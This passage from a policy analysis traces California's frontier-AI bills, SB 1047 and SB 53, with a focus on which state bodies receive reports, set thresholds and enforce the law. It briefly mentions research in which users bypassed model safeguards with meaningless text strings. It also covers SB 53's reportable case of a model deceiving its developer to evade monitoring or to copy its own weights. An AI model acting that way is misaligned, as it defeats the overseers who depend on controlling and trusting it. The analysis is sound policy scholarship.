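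Auditors would have made up for some of this. They were to examine each developer's compliance every year, with access to its unredacted records, and list any violations in their reports. But an audit of one company would not have shown the state whether several developers were having the same kind of incident. The Division would have received incident reports from all of them and published what it learned. Under the enrolled text, only the Attorney General would have received all the reports, with no duty to publish any of them.

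The public might still have obtained some of these reports through the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The bill exempted the protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General from the Act. It did not exempt incident reports or compliance statements, although the Attorney General could have relied on the Act's general exemptions to withhold them.

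### The nine seats

The Board kept its place in GovOps and its starting date of 1 January 2026. The enrolled text divided the seats as follows.

| Seats | Required background | Appointed by | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source community | Governor | Required |
| 1 | AI industry | Governor | Required |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor | Required |
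| 1 | AI safety | Governor | Required |
| 1 | Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor | Required |
| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly | Not required |
| 2 | None specified | Senate Rules Committee | Not required |

The three new expert seats matched the main routes to critical harm. The Speaker, instead of the governor, would have chosen the academics. The governor would still have appointed five of the nine members, or 56 percent, down from 60 percent in the June design.

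The enrolled text added rules on conflicts of interest. Members had to be free of outside influence and could not take instructions from anyone. They could not have a financial interest in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board", either at appointment or while serving. The industry member therefore could not have owned shares in a company that trained covered models, and probably could not have worked for one. Suitable candidates might have included the founder of a smaller AI company or a retired executive who had sold their shares. The rule protected the Board's impartiality, but it would have excluded most people with current experience of building these models.

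A more serious weakness in the Board's independence was that whoever appointed a member could dismiss them at any time, even though members could serve for up to eight consecutive years. A governor could have replaced a member whose vote they disliked, although it would have been unlawful to tell that member how to vote.

The bill described the Board as "independent of the Department of Technology" but did not define the phrase. It meant that CDT's director would not supervise the Board. Both bodies would still have been in GovOps, and the bill did not make the Board independent of that agency.

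### Regulator, check or adviser

The Board had one important power. GovOps's compute thresholds, auditing rules and safety guidance had to "be approved by the Board of Frontier Models before taking effect". The June text did not make clear whether the Board had to vote on the rules.

GovOps could not have ignored a refusal, so the Board would have been more than an advisory body. But it would not have been a regulator in the usual sense. It could not have written its own rules, and nothing in the text let it amend GovOps's. It would have received no filings from companies and could not have investigated them or taken them to court. The conflict-of-interest rule referred to companies "subject to regulation by the board", but no other provision let the Board regulate a company directly.

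The Board is best described as a check on GovOps. Calvin wrote that it remained "to oversee the work of" the agency on the bill. In practice, its influence might have gone further. The Board would have included specialists in AI and biological weapons, whom GovOps had little reason to employ. Because GovOps would have needed the Board's approval, it would probably have consulted the members while drafting.

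The Board would have been a much weaker check on the governor. The secretary who leads GovOps answers to the governor, who could also have appointed and dismissed a majority of the Board. A governor who wanted a particular threshold could therefore have pressured both GovOps, which would have written the rule, and the Board, which would have approved it. The Senate could have refused to confirm the governor's nominees, and the Legislature's four appointees could have objected to a rule, but those four would not have had the votes to block it by themselves.

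The Board could also have stopped new rules by doing nothing, because the text set no deadline for its decisions. The text also didn't specify a quorum or what would happen if the Board rejected a draft. GovOps would have had a year from the Board's first day to write three documents, so slow appointments could easily have pushed approval past January 2027.

The law would still have applied during a delay. As in the June text, the old thresholds would have stayed in force. Audits would have gone ahead without state rules, and developers would still have had to publish protocols and report incidents. An empty Board could therefore have left the law out of date, but it could not have kept every model off the market, whereas a failure to accredit auditors under the June text might have.

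### What the change would have saved

The public steps of the budget process show little about what the Division would have cost, though complaints about "institutional overhead" suggest it would have been expensive. Both Appropriations committees put SB 1047 on their suspense files, but their cost limits are so low that even a bill paying for two analysts would go there.

At the August hearing, Wicks said that California had a difficult budget and that her committee had to be judicious about which bills went forward. She did not give a cost for SB 1047 or say that money was the reason for the amendments. The enrolled text set no budget for GovOps or the Board, gave no staff numbers and appropriated no money.

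Removing the Division made the state's role smaller but might not have reduced the cost to taxpayers. The amendments would have saved some money by removing the Division's reviews, committees and publications. But GovOps would still have needed people to write two sets of regulations and a guidance document every year, and the Board would have had nine members and perhaps an executive officer to support. The Attorney General would have needed staff to handle the filings. The bill also no longer let the state recover its costs from developers. For example, if the Division would have cost $5 million a year and the new arrangement $2 million, general taxpayers would have paid $2 million a year more under the new arrangement than under the Division once fees covered the Division's costs.

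### Which objections the amendments met

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Wiener said the amendments had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

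The letter to Newsom still objected to how GovOps and the auditors would work together. Developers had to consider GovOps's safety guidance, but they did not have to follow it or an auditor's recommendations. But audits were compulsory, GovOps would write the rules for them, and auditors had to assess whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" to prevent harm. An auditor might have reported that a developer had failed to take reasonable care because it had departed from the guidance. The developer would then have had to publish that finding and send it to the Attorney General. The guidance could therefore have come to work like a rule.

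Anthropic thought this outcome unlikely but worried about the ambiguous wording. The concern was reasonable. Moving the Division's powers to another agency did not remove the problem Anthropic had complained about in July, because GovOps had no more experience of frontier models than the Division would have had, and its auditing rules would be binding. The Board's approval offered some protection against badly designed rules. A court would also have had to agree with an auditor's finding before a developer faced any penalty.

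Several of the company's other requests failed. The Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had wanted 15 days to report an incident, arguing that a shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with it, but the bill kept its 72-hour limit. The bill also kept the rules on identifying large cloud-computing customers. A year later, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic still wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the 2024 effort.

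The Division mattered much less to the Chamber of Commerce's case. The consulting firm Encina Advisors completed a study of the bill, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), on 12 August, three days before the amendments. The study, which appears on a CalChamber website, concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state. It attributed this to uncertainty about liability and did not mention the Division.

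Its specific criticisms were about which companies the bill would cover and whether they could comply. The study asked whether the $100 million cost test included researchers' salaries, data, or earlier training runs. It called the compute thresholds arbitrary and warned that startups would meet them as computing power grew. It also cited research in which users bypassed the safeguards of several leading models with strings of meaningless text. It argued that a developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk if outsiders could defeat any safeguard.

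The last of these was the best point, and the amendments partly addressed it by replacing the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care". A company that had tested its model thoroughly and used sensible safeguards could then have defended itself even if someone found a way round them. The question about costs was weaker, because the bill already based the test on the market price of the computing power used in training, excluding salaries and data. The warning about startups did not account for the same test, which would have exempted models that were cheap to train.

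Encina Advisors offered little evidence for its prediction that companies would leave. Most of its figures described the size of the industry, such as the $27.4 billion that Bay Area AI startups raised in 2023. It also counted 111,259 jobs in a category that covers research in engineering and the physical and life sciences generally, so many of them had nothing to do with AI. None of these numbers shows how many firms the bill would have driven out, and Encina acknowledged that the potential loss was hard to quantify. It also described a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 percent increase, when the correct figure is about 132 percent.

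The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had also objected to the bill as a whole, arguing in a 2 August letter to Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment, weaken the country's technological lead and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Having a different state agency write the thresholds gave investors who believed this little reason to change their minds.

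Some critics outside the industry took the same view after seeing the amendments. In a 19 August letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited Wiener and the Assembly with making the bill clearer and more flexible, but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

Removing the Division therefore addressed the objection to creating a new office with wide discretion, which Anthropic had pressed. The amendments also eased some complaints about liability by changing the standard of care and limiting penalties. They could not satisfy opponents who thought California should not hold developers responsible for catastrophic misuse of their models, or should leave the subject to the federal government.

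### The final votes

According to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the bill, the Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, seven more than it needed, and the Senate agreed to the amended bill the next day by 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

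## The veto of September 2024 and the expert report that followed

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, twenty days after it reached him. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, while summarizing the bill, and gave no opinion of the board.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom thought a model's cost and computing power were a poor guide to its danger. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also thought such a law might hold back useful innovation.

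He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

Finally, Newsom wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and to keep pace with the technology. As examples of such work, he cited the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks and the studies of AI threats to critical infrastructure that he had ordered from state agencies in 2023.

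Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve. He called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress failed to act.

Newsom's point about small models, which the Chamber of Commerce coalition had also made, was correct. A specialized biology model could pose serious risks and cost far less than $100 million to train. But this was a reason to regulate some smaller models as well as the large ones. Apart from the risk of complacency, Newsom did not explain why the state should leave large models unregulated in the meantime.

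The argument that rules should depend on how a model is used was less convincing for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A law against biased decisions can sensibly be stricter with software that screens job applicants than with software that corrects spelling. But someone seeking help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot, and a thief who copied a model's weights could use them for any purpose.

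Newsom did not specify how much evidence would have been enough. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection connected his objection to the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma is that governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, while those that wait for proof may be too late to prevent harm.

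### Little evidence about the Board

None of these reasons concerned the Board, GovOps's new duties or the cost of a new state body. Newsom did make that kind of argument in another 2024 veto, included in the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024). He rejected a bill on zero-emission vehicles partly because it created a new program during a $44.9 billion budget shortfall.

Newsom's silence on the cost of SB 1047 does not show that he approved of the Board. A governor needs only one reason to veto a bill, and Newsom sometimes gives none, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*. The veto is weak evidence about agency design. It does not show that he would have signed the bill without the Board, or accepted the Board in a bill with a different threshold.

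Newsom's demand for adaptability was his objection most relevant to the proposed state bodies. He did not mention that GovOps would revise the compute thresholds every year. Those revisions would have met only part of his objection, because the bill itself fixed the $100 million cost test. A law can keep pace with technology only if the Legislature amends it often or lets an agency update it, so his argument could have supported giving the state bodies more discretion.

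### Reactions and suspected motives

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". The next day he promised to try again, according to Bloomberg's *Author of vetoed California AI bill says issue not going away* (2024). The Legislature did not override the veto, which would have required a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate in August would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short.

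Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the final bill imperfect but "a promising first step", KQED reported. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line response to the governor, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. This fairly describes the duty to publish a protocol but omits the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

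The bill's opponents welcomed the veto. In a statement from CalChamber (2024), California Chamber of Commerce president Jennifer Barrera thanked Newsom and said SB 1047 would have stifled innovation. Google, Meta and OpenAI had also opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Some press coverage suggested motives that Newsom had not given. An article reposted by the blog meetrajeshwar (2024) had the headline *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* and quoted an observer who considered him "actually quite risk-averse". Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, replied that the governor rejected a "friend-or-enemy framing" of the technology industry and had signed numerous other AI bills that month. Newsom may have given way to the companies' lobbying or agreed with their arguments. The veto would have looked the same in both cases,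 and neither explanation depends on what he thought of the Board.

### The Joint California Policy Working Group

Newsom turned to outside experts for the evidence he wanted. In September 2024 he asked three people to help California develop an approach to generative AI:

- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace;
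- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments and released the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It proposed principles based on "trust but verify", meaning that lawmakers should use what developers know about their own models but have outsiders check what they claim.

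The group argued that governments could act on evidence from simulations, scientific reasoning and the history of other industries before anyone had been harmed. It compared this to knowing what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. It also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

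The Working Group did not examine whether California needed a new AI regulator. Several people who commented on its draft doubted that the state had enough technical expertise, and some feared that badly run regulation could do more harm than good. The final report summarizes these comments under topics outside its scope, so it neither endorses nor rejects an office like the Division or the Board. Some of its proposals, however, would have required a public body to carry them out.

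### Who would carry out the proposals

#### Transparency

Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to publish more about their data, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and the effects of their models in use. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers had averaged 31 percent for transparency about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for transparency about the effects of their models.

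The group expected the public to do most of the checking, because governments have limited resources and journalists, academics and other citizens often notice harms first. An agency or certified auditor might receive some confidential material, but the group did not name one. This plan was closer to the August version of SB 1047 than to the February version, in which the Division was the main reader of developers' disclosures.

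#### Third-party assessment

The Working Group distinguished independent assessors from a company's own staff and contractors. Many developers' terms of service prohibited safety research, so outsiders who tested a model risked losing access to it or being sued. The group proposed a legal safe harbour for these outsiders, like the protections for researchers who look for software security flaws.

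The report suggested that states could use the expertise and equipment of federal AI institutions for standardized tests. It did not assign any California office to accredit auditors or write rules for them, as versions of SB 1047 had. Some commenters warned that the field still lacked agreed standards and that assessors struggled to get access to the models.

#### Whistleblowers

Many existing laws protect workers who report illegal conduct, but they may not protect an employee who reports that a company broke its own safety policy by releasing a model, which is not necessarily illegal. The Working Group advised lawmakers to consider protecting employees who make such reports, and to weigh the benefits of covering contractors against the burden of extra reporting channels. Reports might go to the company's board or to a designated government office, but the group did not choose between them.

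#### Incident reporting

Bommasani and colleagues gave government its clearest role here. They proposed a state-run system in which developers would have to report specified events and users could report them voluntarily. The system would start with a short list of harms, since too many trivial reports could hide the important ones, and the agency running it would review the list as it learned more. The agency would share reports with agencies that have authority over the type of harm involved, and might pass anonymized findings to other developers.

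The group did not specify which agency should run the system. It came closest to an opinion on agency design when it favoured working through existing regulators, suggesting that they could deal with many AI harms under their current powers and that using them could reduce the need for new institutions. The reports might still reveal gaps in those powers that required new legislation.

An existing agency would need staff who could understand the reports. The Working Group cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyber incidents. California's costs should be much lower because it would oversee far fewer companies, but even a small caseload can require expensive specialists. The group also warned that companies might not report everything, since compliance with some mandatory reporting systems in other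 fields was poor.

#### Thresholds

The Working Group compared four ways to decide which companies a law should cover: the developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees; the cost of building the model; the model's capabilities; and its effect on society. It advised against relying on ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm can build a powerful model. It also opposed using training compute alone, because more efficient methods were reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, and developers were increasingly improving results by using more compute while a model answered questions.

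This supported Newsom's criticism of SB 1047, but the group also identified a problem with his alternative. A company can estimate compute before training starts, but learns a model's capabilities only after building it and its effects only after release. A law that required precautions before training could not easily depend on capabilities or effects. The group thought compute might work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for models that needed closer scrutiny.

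The Working Group also wanted a way to replace a measure, as well as change its numerical limit. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the regulator consider other criteria, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the compute threshold. The Working Group did not propose a California equivalent. It did note, based on experience with a New York AI law, that companies may largely ignore a rule if they alone decide whether it applies to them. This suggests that someone outside the company should be able to check.

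### Examples from other industries

The case for outside checks drew heavily on examples from the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies publicly encouraged doubt about the harms of smoking even though their own research had confirmed them. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming well, but the company called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argued that a company with a financial interest in a product should not be the only one able to assess its risks, though they did not accuse AI developers of the same conduct.

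The expert group used the early internet to argue for acting soon. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted him, but the underlying weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as the network grew. The group also concluded from the case that courts and existing regulators still deal with new technology when there is no specific law, but that the regulators may lack jurisdiction.

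The more encouraging examples were pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, which protected people without destroying the industries they regulated. The Working Group acknowledged that all three are easier to regulate within one territory than AI is. Pesticide regulation relied on specialist agencies. The US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the products, while California's Department of Pesticide Regulation could fine users for violations and fund safer practices. The Working Group used these cases to show how regulation can work, but did not ask whether AI would need its own specialist agency.

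Its aviation example was more relevant to who should receive incident reports. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines, so a pilot can report a mistake without going directly to the regulator. California could similarly have one office learn from AI incidents and another punish violations.

### The Little Hoover Commission's AI Council

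Another proposal for a state AI body came in December 2024, when the Little Hoover Commission recommended creating a state AI council in a report on California government's own use of AI. The commission is an independent agency that advises the governor and Legislature on how to run state government. It has nine public members and four legislators, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

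The commission made nine recommendations, which Industry Insider — California listed in *Little Hoover to Circle Back on AI in Government Report*. They included an AI computing center, general-purpose AI tools for state workers, better purchasing and risk assessment, and a legislative committee to oversee AI in the public sector. Government Technology reported that the commission also wanted mandatory AI training for state employees.

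Its council for overseeing the state's own use of AI is not a replacement for the Board of Frontier Models. That oversight involves deciding, for example, whether a department should buy a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and what safeguards the contract should require. The state can do much of this as an employer and customer, but it needs legal authority over private companies to make a developer report stolen model weights or publish a safety protocol, even if the developer sells nothing to the state.

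The two kinds of oversight can overlap, since a company might improve a product for all its customers to win a state contract. But a developer that did not want the contract could ignore its terms. The commission scheduled a hearing for 27 August 2026 to review what the state had done about its recommendations.

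## 2025: SB 53 divides the work among existing state bodies

Wiener's next bill on frontier AI, SB 53, initially created no state regulator. The version that the Senate passed in May 2025 protected employees of the largest AI developers if they reported serious dangers, and set up a group to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also included. The Senate vote was 37 to 0, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

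Wiener added the oversight provisions in July, three weeks after the Joint California Policy Working Group published its final report. Over the next two months, legislators moved many of the new state duties between offices and dropped others. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### July: almost everything with the Attorney General

The July text gave nearly all the state's work to the Attorney General. Developers would report safety incidents within 15 days to that office, which would review the reports and could sue companies that broke the law. From 2027, the office could also use regulations to change which companies the law covered as "large developers."

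On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expanded the Attorney General's role. Its amendments required developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, and the version printed the next day required auditors to send the Attorney General a summary of each audit. The committee chose 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, because few firms could yet audit an AI company. The Attorney General would also publish an annual summary of incidents and whistleblower reports.

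The committee noted that SB 1047 would have used a board to adjust the law's scope. It explained that someone would have to adjust the scope as training became more efficient, but not why the Attorney General was a better choice than a board. The Attorney General's discretion was also limited, because the definition could cover only well-resourced companies at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, the office had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

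### September: the duties move

Two sets of amendments in early September changed this plan. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a collection of the bill's versions and analyses, shows that the 2 September version dropped the audits and covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million in July.

The 5 September version sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) instead of the Attorney General. It also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which companies were covered. CDT would study the definitions and advise the Legislature on them, but only the Legislature could change them. The Attorney General kept responsibility for lawsuits and whistleblower reports, and the CalCompute group stayed in GovOps.

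The rewrite came so late that some of the paperwork was out of date. In the Senate's analysis of the 5 September version, a statement from Wiener's office still said developers would report incidents to the Attorney General. The Assembly's presiding officer sent the bill back to the privacy committee, according to a CalMatters transcript, and the committee heard it again on 11 September. The Assembly passed it the next day by 45 votes to 7, according to the Senate's analysts, who did not yet have the roll call. The Senate, which had voted unanimously for a much smaller version in May, agreed to the changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to its *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

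### Why the design changed

The only official reason for the changes was general. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the September hearing, says they were made "to address opposition concerns". It gives that reason for a long list of changes, including those to the audits, the Attorney General's rule-making power, the range of reportable incidents and the size of the penalties. It does not explain why the reports should go to OES in particular.

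OES had one relevant qualification, since it contains the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's cybersecurity work and shares information about threats. Cost may also have been a factor. In August the Attorney General's Department of Justice had told legislators that it could not do the work without extra funding. Sixteen days after the hearing on those costs, responsibility for the incident reports had moved to another office. No official document connects the two events, so the link is a guess.

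The Working Group had favoured independent assessment, and the privacy committee acknowledged that the audit requirement followed the group's advice, so the expert report cannot explain why the requirement was dropped. The final text requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how far outsiders were involved in testing each new model. A company could apparently meet the disclosure rule by truthfully stating that no outsider took part.

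The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and more time to investigate incidents. They also argued that a revenue test would miss small companies with dangerous models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. On this point they were closer than the bill was to the Working Group's report, which had given the same warning about company size. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that a legal duty would prevent companies from cutting back their voluntary safety disclosures to compete.

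### How the enacted law works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold after another 2 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning by its developer. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

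#### Published frameworks and release reports

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework includes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

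The law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework. Each company chooses its own commitments, and the state can penalize it for breaking them. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones. A company must review its framework every year. It may weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

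When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Companies may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

#### Confidential summaries of internal use

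An AI company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. Large developers must therefore send OES summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to OES.

The July version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments. Under the enacted text, only OES receives the summaries, and it must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. The business groups still worried that criminals or foreign governments might break into the state's files. The law requires OES to take "all necessary precautions" but does not specify technical safeguards.

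#### Incident reports

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access to or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
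- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The privacy committee thought law enforcement could respond faster than OES. The company still has 15 days to file its report with OES, so OES could learn of an emergency two weeks after the police do.

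The 5 September amendments removed a fifth category, which would have required a developer to report the first time one of its models reached a danger threshold in the company's own safety protocol. The state would then have learned of a dangerous capability before anyone misused it.

#### What the state does with the information

OES must review the reports from developers and may review reports from the public. OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. The California Public Records Act does not apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or reports from protected employees.

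The law instead requires annual reports. From 1 January 2027, OES must give the Legislature and governor anonymized, combined information about incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. CDT must send the Legislature its advice on the definitions by that date and every year after.

OES can make only one kind of regulation: it may designate a federal law or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident-reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal standard then complies with California's rules by meeting it, even if that standard doesn't require a report to California. Such a regulation could therefore reduce the number of reports OES receives.

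#### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The July version had allowed up to $10 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01 percent of that revenue, although several violations could add up.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must also report an incident within 15 days, but SB 53 provides no civil penalty if it fails to do so. Other laws might still apply.

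### Powers that no state body holds

Under SB 53, no state official approves a developer's framework or decides whether its precautions are good enough. A developer can release a model without waiting for state review. The law gives no office the power to inspect a company, test a model or demand the unredacted version of a published document. The Attorney General could use general investigative powers or a lawsuit to look for evidence, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

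SB 53 also omits the power to change the compute threshold, one of two numerical thresholds that SB 1047 would have let GovOps revise. CDT may recommend new definitions based on what models can do, which is a broader scope, but its recommendations have no legal effect. The 10^26 figure stays in force unless the Legislature changes it.

The table compares SB 53 with three versions of SB 1047: the bill as introduced, the version with the five-member Board, and the final text that Newsom vetoed.

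| Function | February 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Division | Division, supervised by the Board | Attorney General | OES |
| Thresholds | Fixed in the bill | Division sets them by regulation | GovOps sets them, with Board approval | Only the Legislature can change them; CDT advises |
| Safety guidance | Division issues it; some developers must follow it | Division issues it; developers must consider it | GovOps issues it, with Board approval | None |
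| Auditors | Division accredits them; audits are optional | Division accredits them; certificate needed from 2028 | GovOps writes binding rules, with Board approval; annual audits | No audits |
| Compliance review | Division reviews annual filings | Division reviews annual filings | Private auditors report each year; no state review required | No body has this duty |
| Penalties | Attorney General sues | Attorney General sues | Attorney General sues; largest penalties require harm or an imminent threat | Attorney General sues for up to $1 million per violation |
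| CalCompute | CDT hires consultants to create it | CDT hires consultants to create it | GovOps consortium plans it | GovOps consortium plans it, if funded |

The CalCompute consortium is the only new body in SB 53. It would have 14 unpaid members, more than the final Board of Frontier Models, but no authority over AI companies. The Secretary of Government Operations would appoint eight members, and the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint three each. If the Legislature provides the money, the consortium would have to write a plan for the computing cluster by 1 January 2027 and would then dissolve.

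### One stolen model under four designs

Suppose that on 1 March a developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its most powerful model. The intruder can run the model without the developer's safeguards and retrain it for any purpose. Nobody has been hurt yet, and the developer does not know who the intruder is.

Under the February 2024 bill, the developer would have had to report to the Frontier Model Division within 72 hours, by 4 March. The Division could have advised the Attorney General if it suspected that weak security had broken the law, and it would later have published the report without the company's name. The June version kept the same deadline and recipient, with the Board above the Division.

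Under the final version of SB 1047, the report would have gone to the Attorney General, also by 4 March, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The loss of a leading model to an unknown thief would very probably have qualified. The Attorney General would have had no duty to publish the report or pass it to a technical expert, but at least one state office would have known about the theft.

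Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the theft to the state, because a theft of weights is reportable only when it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. The July version of SB 53 had no such condition, so the developer would have had to report the theft to the Attorney General by 16 March.

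Suppose the thief then uses the copy in an attack that injures someone on 1 August, and the company learns on 20 August that its model was involved. Its report is due 15 days later, by 4 September, which is six months after it discovered the theft. If the company never learns of its model's involvement, the 15-day period never begins.

Financial damage alone may not make the theft reportable either. If criminals used the stolen model in a cyberattack that caused $300 million of losses but hurt nobody, the theft would still not be reportable. Losses above $1 billion could count as harm from a catastrophic risk, but an attack that people directed closely might fall outside the definition, which covers a cyberattack that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight".

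The law treats an escape differently if the model deceived its developer to copy its weights elsewhere. The company might then have to report this before anyone is injured, provided that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The state could also learn of the theft in two other ways. A large developer must follow the security practices in its framework, and the Attorney General could sue if it had not. An employee who manages such risks could also tell the Attorney General if they reasonably believed that the theft created a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Both depend on somebody choosing to disclose the theft. The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include thefts that cause damage to property, but it uses this definition to decide which employees the law protects, so it does not widen the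 company's duty to report.

The privacy committee said the narrower wording limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Legislators had some reason to narrow the July text. It covered any unauthorized access to the weights, which could have included an employee opening a file without permission, and the Working Group had warned that trivial reports could hide important ones. But legislators could have excluded such cases by covering only the theft of a complete, usable copy. If developers don't have to report until someone is injured, the state can miss the period when a warning would be most useful.

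### What the work was expected to cost

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) contains the main cost estimates. The committee prepared it for a hearing on 20 August, when the bill still directed incident reports to the Attorney General.

| Body | Work | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Incident reports, investigations, publications and enforcement | $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year |
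| GovOps | CalCompute consortium until January 2027 | $2.5 million in total |
| University of California | Running CalCompute, if placed there | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Labor Commissioner | Enforcing whistleblower protections | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Courts | Hearing cases | About $1,000 per courtroom hour |
| OES | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | None given |
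| CDT | Annual advice on definitions | None given |

The Department of Justice expected to need eight staff (lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and outside consultants. The cost comes to about $250,000 a year for each position. GovOps planned to use contract workers because of the short deadline, but could not give a breakdown of its $2.5 million.

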